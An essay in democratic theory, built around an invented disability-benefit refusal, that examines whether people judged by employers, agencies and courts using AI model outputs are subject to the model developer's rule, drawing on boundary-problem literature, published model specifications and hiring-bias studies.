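# Indirect Subjection: When Employers, Agencies and Courts Act on the Outputs of AI Models

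## The question and the ideas it depends on

Indirect subjection is a disputed relation between a person and the developer of an AI model, the organisation that trains the model and chooses which values to train into it. A developer gives orders only to its own staff, but employers, public agencies and courts use its models' outputs when they make decisions about people. A standard that the developer trained into a model, such as what counts as merit or as a believable story, can therefore bind someone who has never used the model. Whether that person is then subject to the developer's rule as well as the institution's is mainly a question for democratic theory, the part of political philosophy that asks who has a right to take part in which decisions. The answer also depends partly on law and on evidence about how closely institutions follow a model's outputs.

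The question is already practical, because general-purpose models, which can summarise, draft and assess text on almost any subject, are in use in hiring, in public agencies that handle asylum and health-cover claims, and in courts. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, begins by stating that AI systems "already govern", and the examples include filtering applicants and triaging claims. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) says more cautiously that as these systems come to allocate benefits and determine eligibility, the question becomes whether they rule and, if so, by what right. This is the better starting point, because wide influence over decisions is not enough to count as governing. Someone who writes a standard medical textbook, for example, influences thousands of diagnoses without governing any patient.

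### A refused claim

Suppose a woman applies to a public agency for a disability allowance. The agency's rules require her to give a credible account of when her illness began and how it limits her. In her ninety-page file, she gives two dates for the onset, fourteen months apart. Her doctor explains in a letter on page 71 that the illness comes and goes and that patients often date its beginning differently from one interview to the next. The officer who handles the claim reads a one-page summary that a model produced from the file. The summary mentions the conflicting dates in its first line, next to the word "inconsistent", but leaves out the doctor's letter. The officer refuses the claim and signs the refusal.

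A company in another country, the developer, trained the model. A second company, the vendor, built a case-handling product on the model and sold it to the agency. The deployment chain is the sequence from the developer, through the vendor and the adopting institution (here the agency), to the person whose case the institution decides.

The developer contributed a choice of values. In training, it rewarded some kinds of output over others, and in the process the model acquired a tendency to count a changed date against the person who gave it. Such a tendency is a model norm, a standard that a model applies in its outputs, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Developers do write down some of their intentions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. According to the document,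 it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes what the model does. But a norm as specific as one about changed dates in disability claims would more likely grow out of something general, such as a preference for accuracy, or out of the training data without anyone intending it.

The vendor configured the model, perhaps instructing it to keep to one page and put discrepancies first. If the vendor had also told it always to report medical explanations, the same model might have produced a summary on which the claim succeeded. The developer decides how much the vendor can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses the company's document on how its models should behave, describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on the models can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. So the vendor may have been unable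 to remove the norm about dates, or it may have been able to remove it but left it in place, very possibly because it never noticed it. The vendor may also have added the norm itself.

The agency made the decision. It has the legal power to grant and refuse allowances, and it bought the product and told its officers how to use it. The refusal is a binding decision, meaning one that its maker claims the right to impose or can enforce. Only the agency, of everyone in the chain, claims that right over the claimant.

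Possibly no one in the chain sees all of it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) borrows the term "accountability horizon" from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues to describe each party's limited view beyond its own contract partners. The agency knows its vendor but may know almost nothing about how the developer trained the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of a chain may not know about risks that arose earlier in it. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' work interacts, and so appear only in use. The third reason fits the claimant's case well. A mild tendency to pick out conflicting dates does little harm on its own, but it can defeat a claim when combined with an instruction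 to lead with discrepancies and a page limit that leaves no room for the doctor's letter.

The developer may be ignorant too. The maker of a tool for one task knows what the tool is for and often works on it with the customer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, cannot foresee many of its eventual uses. In the invented case, the developer may not know that the agency exists. That makes it odd to regard the developer as a ruler, although legislators also bind many people they have never heard of.

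Lawmakers have begun to divide duties along the chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on those models, and "deployers" who use the systems. If a company further down the chain changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk under the Act, that company legally becomes its provider, and the original provider must cooperate with it. The main legal burden could therefore shift to the vendor if it had turned a general assistant into a tool for deciding benefit claims. These rules assign duties for keeping a product safe and lawful. They do not settle whether anyone besides the agency holds a kind of power over the claimant that would entitle her to a part in how that power is exercised.

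The developer's own scheme of relationships does not include the claimant among the parties the model is there to help either. Anthropic names three "principals" for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on the model, and the end users. In the invented case, the vendor would be an operator and the officer an end user, but the claimant, whom the file is about, would not be a principal.

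### Who may vote on who may vote

Suppose she objects that nobody asked her, or anyone like her, how a model should weigh a changed date. As a citizen, she can vote for the legislature that oversees the agency, but she has no vote in the developer's country or in the company. Whether she should have some say there is an instance of the boundary problem, which is democratic theorists' name for the question of who should be entitled to take part in which democratic decisions. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, credits the name to a 1983 article by Frederick Whelan.

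A vote cannot settle who should be allowed to vote. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, mentions a local referendum on congestion charges in Stockholm in which only city residents could vote, though many thought suburban commuters should have had a vote too. An earlier referendum could decide whether to admit the commuters, but then someone must decide whether commuters may vote in that one, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection to letting "the people" draw the boundary, since the proposal assumes we already know who they are.

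Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes of this sort. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose work together with Whelan's began the modern discussion, largely agreed. Arrhenius finds this too pessimistic. He distinguishes democracy as a method for making decisions from democracy as an ideal about the fair distribution of power. A method does not specify who should vote, but a view about why people deserve a share in power will usually imply something about which people deserve it. This reply seems right, and it shows that the regress defeats only the attempt to settle the boundary by voting. The harder task is still to say what the ideal implies, and two principles dominate the attempts to do so.

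The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the idea to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. The modern version began with Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that anyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in governing. He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he soon began to worry about it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections because those elections mattered so much to them.

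In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin took the step that Dahl had hesitated to take. He extended the principle to every interest that any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect. A principle that counts only actual effects cannot determine who should belong to a group, because those effects depend on what the group decides, which depends on who already belongs to it. Andrić reports that Goodin accepted the consequence that, in principle, virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. Many theorists treat that consequence as a reason to give up the principle.

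Under the all-subjected principle, everyone subjected to a decision, and no one else, should have a say in it. Dahl is again the usual source. By 1989 he was writing that every adult subject to a government and its laws has an unqualified right to belong to the demos, the body of people who share in ruling. The principle connects having a say with being governed, and it appears to keep the electorate near its familiar size. How near depends on what counts as subjection, which some theorists define by legal obligation and others by coercion or claims of authority. Beckman (2023), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, finds several of these senses mixed together in Dahl's own wording. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, adds that states increasingly write laws that apply to foreigners abroad, such as laws on terrorism, so this principle too would give a say to far more people than its supporters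 tend to expect.

The claimant can rely on either principle against the agency, because its refusal both affects and binds her. The principles may give different answers about the developer. If the summary changed the outcome of her claim, the way the developer trained its model certainly affected her, but whether it also subjected her is disputed.

### Sharing in rule and owing a say

Whether the developer shares in rule over the claimant is a separate question from whether her inclusion claim, her claim to a say in the decision or in the rules behind it, extends to the developer's choice of values. Anyone who accepts the all-subjected principle will expect the same answer to both, since on that principle being ruled is what earns a person a say. But this link between the questions comes from the principle, which needs its own defence.

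Suppose first that the developer knew its model marked people down for changed dates and sold it anyway. The developer would then bear part of the responsibility for the refusal, and might owe the claimant an explanation, a corrected model and perhaps money. But it would not follow that she gets a vote on the next model's values, just as a patient injured by a faulty drug does not get a seat on the manufacturer's board.

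Even if the developer had a share in ruling her, the remedy would still be an open question. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss the worry that alignment, the training of a model towards chosen values, leaves people "indirectly subjected" to standards they do not share. They argue that if a model's norms coerce someone, the coercer is whoever defined the norms, and the model is only the means. They do not conclude that the remedy must be a vote. An assistant that will not buy meat coerces nobody who can switch to another assistant or walk to the shop, so a good supply of differently aligned models might remove the coercion without any democratic procedure.

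Their argument is about users, however, and the claimant is not one. She cannot switch models, because the agency chose the model and she may not know it used one. Still, the agency can switch, and she can vote for the legislature that controls it. A defender of the developer can therefore grant that the developer holds some power over her, but reply that her vote and the agency already give her the say she needs. The strength of that reply depends on whether the agency has real alternatives to the model and knows enough about them to choose.

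Another question is whether a model's values should be put to a vote at all. Goodin says that the inclusion principles identify who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, and that other principles must identify those matters. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, goes further and denies that any general principle of inclusion is adequate, because the right distribution of decision-making power depends on the purpose of the practice. Candidates for a university post have a great deal at stake in the appointment, but it would be absurd to let them vote on it.

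Even if the developer rules nobody, it may still owe people a say. Fung and Gray begin with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. He has no authority over the people in those regions and gives them no commands, but on the all-affected principle they should all have some influence over his project. A developer is in a comparable position when a single choice it makes about training helps some strangers in other countries and harms others. Anyone who objects to the billionaire's conduct on that principle has grounds to think that the developer owes the claimant something, without first having to show that it governs her.

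The claimant might be owed much less than a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that when acid rain from the United States falls on Canada, a fair and effective system of negotiation could satisfy the all-affected principle without giving Canadians a vote in American elections. Fung and Gray mention standing to speak in a public forum and representation by a union. In the claimant's case, an organisation of disabled people might have a right to be heard whenever the developer revises the values it trains its model towards.

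Fung and Gray also count a legal duty on decision makers to review the effects of what they do as a weak and passive form of influence. They disagree here with Valentini, who separates who should decide from how they should decide, and places attention to other people's interests mostly under the second. Beckman draws a similar distinction. On Valentini and Beckman's view, a developer that tested its model on disability files and corrected the fault about dates would have treated claimants better but given them no say. The disagreement matters in practice because a company can consider people's interests much more easily than it can give them a share in its decisions.

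Abiri's distinction between alignment and legitimacy bears on the same point. Even if a model pursues good objectives, people may still ask what right anyone had to set them. But Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that people subject to a power believe its holders exercise it rightfully, and such beliefs can be mistaken. For example, the claimant might resent a developer that owes her nothing, or never think to complain about one that owes her a hearing.

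## Being subjected, being affected and being advised

On almost any view, the refusal subjects the claimant to the agency. Whether it also subjects her to the developer depends on whether subjection consists in legal obligation, coercion or a claim of authority. Theorists developed these accounts mostly for states and associations, so applying them to a company that trains a model takes some care.

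### Being legally bound

In Andrić's statement of the legal version, a person should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if the decision legally binds that person. The reason for accepting this principle is that if some people make the laws and others only have to obey them, the second group does not govern itself.

The definition leaves open what it takes for a law to bind someone. Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius consider several answers in a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), edited by Bowman. The simplest is that a law binds you if you would be liable to prosecution for breaking it. "Liable" here means legally answerable to the courts that enforce the law, however likely or unlikely prosecution is.

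This definition suits criminal law but doesn't cover the claimant. Nobody will prosecute her for failing to give a credible account of her illness. The agency's rule sets the terms on which she can obtain an allowance, much as the law of wills sets the terms on which people can leave their property. Legal philosophers call such laws power-conferring. Goodin and Arrhenius cover them with a wider definition, under which people are subject to a law if officials could apply it to them either when they breach a duty or when they use a legal power. The claimant used a legal power when she applied, so under this definition she is subject to the agency's rules.

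Suppose the agency's manual requires officers to treat conflicting dates as evidence against a claimant. Strictly speaking, that rule binds only the officers. Goodin and Arrhenius raise the same problem about pollution. If a law binds only the people whose activity it restricts, then polluters should have a vote on it and the people who drink the water should not. A test with that result would also let an agency shut claimants out by writing all its rules as instructions to staff. It seems better to say that the refusal binds the claimant because it settles her legal position, and that her interest in a say extends to the instructions that produced it.

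### Being exposed to force

The coercion version uses coercion, instead of legal duty, as the criterion. In Andrić's wording, people should be entitled to take part in a decision if and only if the state that implements it exposes them to coercion.

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, defends a link between coercion and a right to a say. The argument starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy, in which autonomous people set and pursue their own projects. This requires the right mental capacities, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence, which means that nobody subjects them to their will through coercion or manipulation. Coercion sometimes damages people's capacities or leaves them with too few options, but it always invades their independence. For example, a slave whose master allows a wide choice of activities still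 lives under the master's will.

Coercion therefore always needs a justification. Liberals, as Abizadeh describes them, accept a justification that takes everyone's interests and equal status into account, even if no one consults the people concerned. Democrats also require that people who live under coercive power be able to take part, as free equals, in deciding how it is used. An enlightened autocrat's laws could meet the liberal standard but fail the democratic one.

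Abizadeh concludes that foreigners should share control over a state's border policy, because guards and fences coerce them too, including those who never go near the border. The law against murder subjects everyone to a threat, although it changes the behaviour of only a few, and Abizadeh argues that being subject to the threat is enough to require a justification.

David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that prevention is different from coercion. He argued that border controls may restrict people's freedom, but prevention need not undermine their autonomy, so the controls do not give them a democratic say. According to Abizadeh's account in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), Miller considers a threat coercive if it compels someone to do something fairly specific or leaves them without adequate options. In Miller's example, Jane tells Peter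 that she will go with him to any restaurant except one Thai place. She has ruled out one option, but nobody would say that she has coerced him.

Abizadeh agrees about Jane but argues that if she threatens to kill Peter or lock him up for going to the Thai restaurant, she coerces him, however many other restaurants there are. Miller also imagines a landowner on a remote Scottish island who threatens to have trespassers shot. Few people want to land there, but, as Abizadeh points out, few people want to commit murder either, and the law against it is still coercive. Abizadeh seems to have the stronger argument when the threat is of physical force.

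Miller also describes a neighbour who keeps trying to get into your house until the police remove him. You do not have to give him a democratic justification for keeping him out. Abizadeh replies that the demand for democratic justification concerns how people make property laws, not each occasion on which someone relies on them. Likewise, the claimant's complaint has to be about the rules and standards by which the agency decides files like hers, not about being denied a vote on her own file.

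But the refusal probably does not coerce her. The agency has declined to pay her, but it has not used force on her or threatened her to stop her doing something. In this respect she is closer to Peter in the original example, whose friend only withholds her company, although an allowance matters much more than a dinner companion. The refusal may leave her with too few options, a concern that Miller and Abizadeh both take seriously, but they are discussing threats. A defender of the coercion account could reply that the penalties for false claims do threaten her. But those penalties apply whichever way the agency decides, so they do not explain why the refusal in particular is an exercise of rule. Coercion therefore seems too narrow a test for decisions about benefits.

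### Claiming the right to decide

Beckman rejects the coercion account for a more general reason. Fear of punishment can make people do what the law requires, just as fear of a storm can make them stay at home, but neither fear shows that they ought to. Terrorists who threaten to set off a bomb give everyone in the area a good reason to leave, but they don't claim a right to be obeyed. A stamp collectors' club that decides to meet only on Tuesdays has very little power to force its members to comply, but it claims that they should. For Beckman, people become subjects when a recognised system of rules claims the right to regulate their conduct.

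The account draws on two legal philosophers. H.L.A. Hart pointed out that legal systems contain rules about who may make or change other rules. A state's constitution and a club's bylaws both contain rules of this kind. Beckman argues that officials can claim a right to decide only because such rules give them their position.

On Raz's analysis, someone with authority claims that you should do as they decide because they decided it, whatever the decision is, and that you should not act on your own reasons for doing something else. Beckman compares a colleague who advises you to give a lecture next week with an employer who decides that you will give it. The colleague gives you something to take into account, while the employer intends to settle whether you give the lecture.

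Beckman requires what Raz called de facto authority. On Beckman's reading, a body has this when it claims legitimate authority and at least some people believe the claim. The claim alone is not enough, because anyone can make it. An employer whom every worker ignores does not qualify. A person who asks a shopkeeper why the shop is closed on Sundays does not qualify either, even if the shopkeeper mistakes the person for an official and promises to open, because the person never meant to give an order and Beckman holds that nobody can exercise authority by coincidence.

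Once a body has de facto authority, its subjects are all the people whose conduct it claims to regulate, including non-members and those who reject the claim. For example, a housing association that admits only owners but also makes rules for tenants should give the tenants a say if it is to be democratic.

This account fits the claimant's relation to the agency better than the coercion account does. The agency's officers decide her claim as holders of positions the law created, and most people accept their right to do so. The account is less convincing when someone has power without claiming any right to it. Beckman accepts that a tyranny can be so immoral that it lacks de facto authority, and that the people under it then have no claim to democratic inclusion. He acknowledges that critics will object. It is strange that these people should have less claim to a say than the members of a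 stamp club, even if, as one could reply, they suffer a worse wrong than exclusion from a vote.

### Experts, etiquette and four suitors

Beckman uses the same test to explain why some powerful influences fall outside the all-subjected principle. The most important case here is epistemic authority, the authority of experts on what to believe. Suppose a scientific council assesses how well different governments' COVID-19 policies worked. If the council is competent, everyone has a reason to believe its findings. If that made everyone its subject, everyone would be entitled to take part in its work, which is absurd. Beckman answers that an expert body tells people what is true but claims no right to tell them what to do. This holds even when it describes the best way to do something, just as a recipe can be authoritative on how to make muffins without giving anyone a duty to make them.

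The model's summary looks like advice of this kind. It gives the officer a reason to believe that the claimant's dates conflict, and the officer then decides. Advising a ruler is not ruling, so on Beckman's account the claimant would have no right to a say in the norm behind the summary. An officer who treated the word "inconsistent" as an instruction to refuse would, like the shopkeeper, be obeying an order that nobody had given.

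The point about muffins is less reassuring when applied to an agency, because the agency has already decided what it will do with the model's answer. Its rules reject any claim without a credible account, so if an officer accepts the model's finding that the account is not credible, there may be nothing left to decide. Beckman can still say that the agency's rule, not the finding, makes the refusal binding. That is correct about who claims authority, but it does not show that the source of the finding has no power worth sharing.

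The position changes if an epistemic authority also has practical authority, meaning authority over what people do. Beckman's example is a public health department with the legal power to set policy during a pandemic. The department then claims to regulate conduct, and the people whose conduct it regulates should presumptively be included. A comparable case for AI would arise if a statute gave the developer the power to certify accounts as credible or not and required the agency to accept its certificates. The developer would then claim a right to settle part of the claimant's case.

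An agency that simply orders its officers to follow the model is using its own authority over its staff. The developer still claims no authority over the claimant.

Social norms are outside the principle too, because nobody enacted them. No one decided that burping in public is rude, so there was no decision anyone could have been excluded from. A model norm that nobody intended is similar until the developer finds out about it. Nobody can repeal a rule of etiquette, but the developer can then try to train the norm out of its model, so leaving it in is a choice.

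Even a deliberate choice may be private in Beckman's sense. In a standard example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a woman decides which of four suitors to marry, if any. Her decision may matter enormously to all four men, but none of them has a right to take part in it. Nozick used the case against the all-affected principle and explained the men's lack of a right by saying that people own themselves. Valentini, in earlier work that Beckman discusses, instead holds that the choice of whom to marry is a personal freedom the law should protect, so the men's interest in it gives them no right to participate.

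Beckman objects that deciding which matters are private also affects everyone, so supporters of the all-affected principle would have to open that decision to everyone too. Beckman considers the woman's decision private because it claims to regulate only her own conduct. If one of the men declares that she will marry him, that is only talk unless she recognises his authority in the matter. If all five agree to decide collectively, they create a system of rules with authority over her choice, and each would have a claim to take part.

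By this test, the developer's choice of training values is private with respect to the claimant, however much it affects her, because it may regulate the company's staff but does not require her to do anything. The other explanations of Nozick's case are harder to extend to a company. Self-ownership applies to human beings, not companies, and training a model for sale to public agencies is not much like choosing a spouse. Someone can therefore agree that the suitors have no vote because marriage is the woman's own affair, without accepting that a developer should be equally free to ignore the people its choices affect.

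### Laws that reach the whole world

Goodin objects that the all-subjected principle would also spread the vote abroad, because states claim universal jurisdiction, the right to punish some acts no matter who commits them or where. Piracy is the traditional example, and *Proximity Principle, Adieu* adds counterfeiting a state's currency. Goodin and Arrhenius cite the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which prohibits anyone anywhere from giving material support to terrorists.

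They also imagine a Swedish law that makes it a crime to run an online betting site anywhere in the world. If such a law binds everyone, everyone should have a vote on it. To the objection that Sweden has no real authority over people abroad and so only purports to bind them, Goodin and Arrhenius reply that purporting to impose duties without authority is presumptuous, and doubly so without giving those people a vote. They think the problem remains if the test is whether a law coerces people rather than whether it binds them. An Australian who opened a betting site in Sweden would be exposed to Swedish enforcement, since the authorities could at least shut the site down.

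Andrić accepts that people abroad should have a say in laws that bind them and denies that this counts against the principle. A state that legislates for foreigners without including them governs people who have no say in how they are governed. There may be good reasons to do this, but it is less democratic, and the state can avoid the problem by not making such laws. Under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, refraining would not solve the problem, because that version also counts the effects of laws that a state could have made but did not. Beckman answers the objection differently, by arguing that legal institutions cannot determine valid and exclusive claims to obedience beyond their own territory. A state's de facto authority therefore ends at its borders, even if its statutes are written to apply abroad.

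Andrić's reply works well for states. If a state refrains from making a law for foreigners, they don't have to live under it. But the developer already refrains from giving claimants orders, and this doesn't help the woman whose claim failed. If subjection depends on what a powerful body claims, the body can avoid owing anyone a say by claiming nothing, as long as other institutions are willing to act on its standards.

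Some theorists understand subjection more broadly. The political philosopher Nancy Fraser holds that people are subjected when they fall under a governance structure that sets the ground rules for their dealings with one another. These structures include non-state bodies, such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, if they make enforceable rules for important areas of social life. Fraser also counts as subjected the people whom the rules exclude, such as Africans shut out of the world economy. In her view, everyone who is subjected is owed equal consideration.

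One could argue from this that the developer subjects the claimant, by treating the developer, the vendor and the agency as a single governance structure, so that it would not matter that only the agency gives orders. However, Fraser requires enforceable rules. The agency can enforce its refusal, but nobody enforces the norm about changed dates as a rule, and one agency's use of it hardly sets the ground rules for an important area of life. The argument would be stronger for a developer whose norms shaped decisions across many institutions. But counting every standard that institutions adopt as governance would imply that the author of the medical textbook governs patients.

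Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest that the all-subjected principle must be supplemented by the all-affected principle and is best treated as a subset of it. Being ruled would then be one way of being affected, perhaps an especially serious one, and people could have a claim to a say without being ruled. This would help the claimant, but it would give up the firm line between the ruled and the merely affected that made the all-subjected principle attractive.

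### A developer that issues no orders

On the legal account, the developer does not subject the claimant, because its choice of training values imposes no duties on her and determines none of her rights. The developer may subject the vendor, because a contract can bind the vendor to the developer's terms, but the claimant is not a party to that contract. The answer would be less clear if a statute gave the model's standards legal force, as a country does with its neighbour's traffic law in one of Andrić's hypothetical cases.

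The coercion account leads to the same conclusion as long as the developer takes no part in enforcement. Abizadeh defines a body as coercing people if it uses force on them, authorises its agents to use force, or communicates a threat. The agency's officers are not the developer's agents, and the developer has never communicated with the claimant. This counts against Steingrüber and Baum's suggestion that when a model's norms coerce someone, the coercer is whoever defined them, because defining a norm does not in itself amount to using, authorising or threatening force.

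If an immigration authority installed automatic gates and paid the developer to run them, the developer would be physically keeping people out, and those people could say that it was coercing them along with the state. Selling the authority a model that recommends whom to stop would not be enough to support that claim.

For Beckman, too, the answer is mostly no. The developer claims authority over its employees, and may claim some over its vendors if its terms allow it to keep making rules for them and they accept its right to do so. Oddly, a company selling the model could therefore have a better claim to a say in the developer's rules than the woman whose allowance depends on them. She would become the developer's subject only if it claimed a right to regulate her conduct or decide her case, and at least some people accepted that claim. The developer does not claim such a right by publishing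 a document about how a model should behave, because the document sets standards for the developer's own product and requires nothing of her.

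## How a model's norms enter a decision, and when they settle it

The developer gives the claimant no orders, but a standard it trained into its model may still determine whether she gets her allowance. That depends partly on whether the standard the model applied came from the developer, because the vendor and the agency can add their own. It also depends on the summary's decisional weight, meaning how much the officer's decision depended on the model's output.

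### From a published document to a habit

Some norms come from a published document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, the current version of which was published on 29 October 2026. It names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. A model that acted on this value might well have mentioned the doctor's letter. But two conscientious officials could disagree about whether a one-page summary has room for the letter, and an appeal to care would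 not settle the matter.

Companies that build applications on OpenAI's models direct them within the limits OpenAI sets, and users direct them within the limits set by both. OpenAI calls these companies "developers", but they are vendors in the sense used here. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found this ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

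The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier sets out the ranking in detail. The hard rules at the top, called root rules, are mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks. System rules come next. OpenAI sets these too, but they can vary between products or by the user's age. The vendor's instructions rank below these and above the user's. Guidelines come last, and context alone can displace them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Similarly, an instruction to fit a ninety-page file onto one page might displace a guideline about giving context, without anyone at the vendor intending it.

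Apart from the root rules, this text "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the system level, the vendor and the user. OpenAI gives vendors broad latitude because it trusts that vendors who impose overly restrictive rules on end users will be less competitive. Competition may protect the officer who uses the product, but it does little for the claimant, since an agency under pressure to save money might be content with a product that makes claims look weak. OpenAI may also insert its own messages to steer the model, and a vendor may not know that they exist.

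Anthropic relies less on rules. Askell and colleagues generally favour good values and judgment, which the model is supposed to apply to each situation, and they compare this to trusting an experienced professional instead of handing over a checklist. They accept that this makes the model's behaviour less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate. That matters for someone in the claimant's position, because she could read the whole constitution without finding a sentence about changed dates, and the model might still have a settled way of treating them.

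A document affects a model's behaviour only through training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic data (training text written by a model) and to rank responses. In a simple version of ranking, a model writes several summaries of the same file, and a grader, either a person or another model, ranks them according to the document. Training then makes the model more likely to write summaries like those ranked highest. If graders regularly prefer summaries that point out discrepancies, because these look more honest or more careful, the model may learn to point them out everywhere, including in disability claims, even if no one had such claims in mind.

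A model's behavior can differ from its developer's published document. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude. A published document is therefore good evidence of what a developer wanted but weaker evidence of what its model does. To find out how a model treats changed dates, someone has to give it files that differ only in their dates and compare the summaries.

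### What the developer chose and what it left in

Many of a model's norms are not set out in any document. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal of crime fiction and trial reporting about liars who gave themselves away by changing their story. People have written much less about patients whose illness came on gradually. A model could easily learn to suspect anyone whose story changes without learning to make an exception for these patients.

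Deliberate training can also have effects that the developer did not choose. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this is not in the person's interest. The model might generalise that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This defensive attitude could then appear in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions. Similarly, a developer that rewarded its model for catching errors in accounts might find that it also treated medical histories with suspicion.

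A developer can be responsible for norms it did not intend. If it knows about an accidental norm and leaves it in, it has chosen to keep it. A developer that tried to remove the norm and failed, or that never looked for it, does not seem to have chosen a standard for claimants, although it could still be liable for harm. Not looking may be careless if the developer markets its model to benefits agencies, but excusable if it had no reason to expect that use.

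An outsider will often struggle to tell these cases apart. In its constitution, Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for instance in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. If a developer reported such a tendency and its next model still had it, the developer could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. But a developer that tests little will have little to report, so holding developers responsible only for norms they knew about would reward them for not testing.

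Whether others can change a norm matters too. If the vendor knew it could switch off the model's suspicion of changed dates with one sentence, the norm is at least as much the vendor's as the developer's. Being able to change the norm does little to make the vendor responsible if it didn't know the norm existed. OpenAI's changeable defaults support the view that vendors and users share responsibility for what models do. That view is much weaker for habits that no published rule describes, because vendors have no list of them to check.

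### What the vendor and the institution add

The vendor usually gives the model a prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every file. In the invented case, the vendor wrote "List discrepancies first", which is a norm about what matters in a claim. A prompt can also bring out a tendency the model already has. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions not to discriminate appeared to work when models assessed job applicants in a bare test setting. They then added details a real employer would supply, such as a company name, a description of its culture from a public careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of applicants. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men.

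None of the added details mentioned race or gender. The employer did not ask for the resulting preference, so it would be odd to call it the employer's norm. But the preference appeared only with the added context, so it would also be wrong to ignore the employer's part. The experiment also gives a practical reason to distrust a vendor's assurance that it tested the model for bias, unless the vendor tested it with the customer's own prompt.

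The adopting institution adds norms when it writes the criteria. If an employer tells the model to look for applicants who would be "a good fit", the model has to work out what this means. Askell and colleagues want Claude to attend to unstated standards that a response should meet, so a model trained in this way will try to infer the employer's standard from the job description and any other information it has. If those give no clue, the model has only its training to rely on, and may interpret "a good fit" as someone who writes confidently or has never had a gap in employment.

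An institution that leaves a criterion vague, such as "a good fit", lets the developer's norms influence the decision, often without realising it. A requirement of two years' experience with a forklift leaves the model very little to interpret. Recruiters have always filled in vague criteria with their own prejudices. But an employer can ask its recruiter what a good fit means, and different recruiters will usually give different answers, whereas one model may apply the same unstated interpretation to every applicant.

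When a model writes a summary, its norms affect the decision through the facts it selects. The officer in the claimant's case could have disagreed with the word "inconsistent", because it was on the page. But the officer could not weigh a letter without knowing it existed, and the summary gave no reason to look on page 71. An omission is therefore harder to correct than a bad recommendation. An agency that counts how often officers overrule the model will not notice the omission, because the model made no recommendation to overrule.

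A large field experiment in recruitment shows that changing how decision makers get their information can change whom they choose. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group, using the interview and a standardised test. AI-led interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after thirty days. The effect was apparently good for both the applicants and the firm. The experiment does not isolate the effect of any particular norm, since an interviewer's manner and consistency could matter as much as its choice of questions. But it is evidence that a model can influence outcomes even when people make every decision.

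### Which applicants the models prefer

Researchers usually test for preferences in hiring by changing one detail of an application and keeping the rest the same. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned social identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, and scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these modest differences would change the probability of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points for otherwise similar candidates.

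In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 professions. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences in quality could not explain the result. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases. Most also tended to choose the candidate listed first in the prompt.

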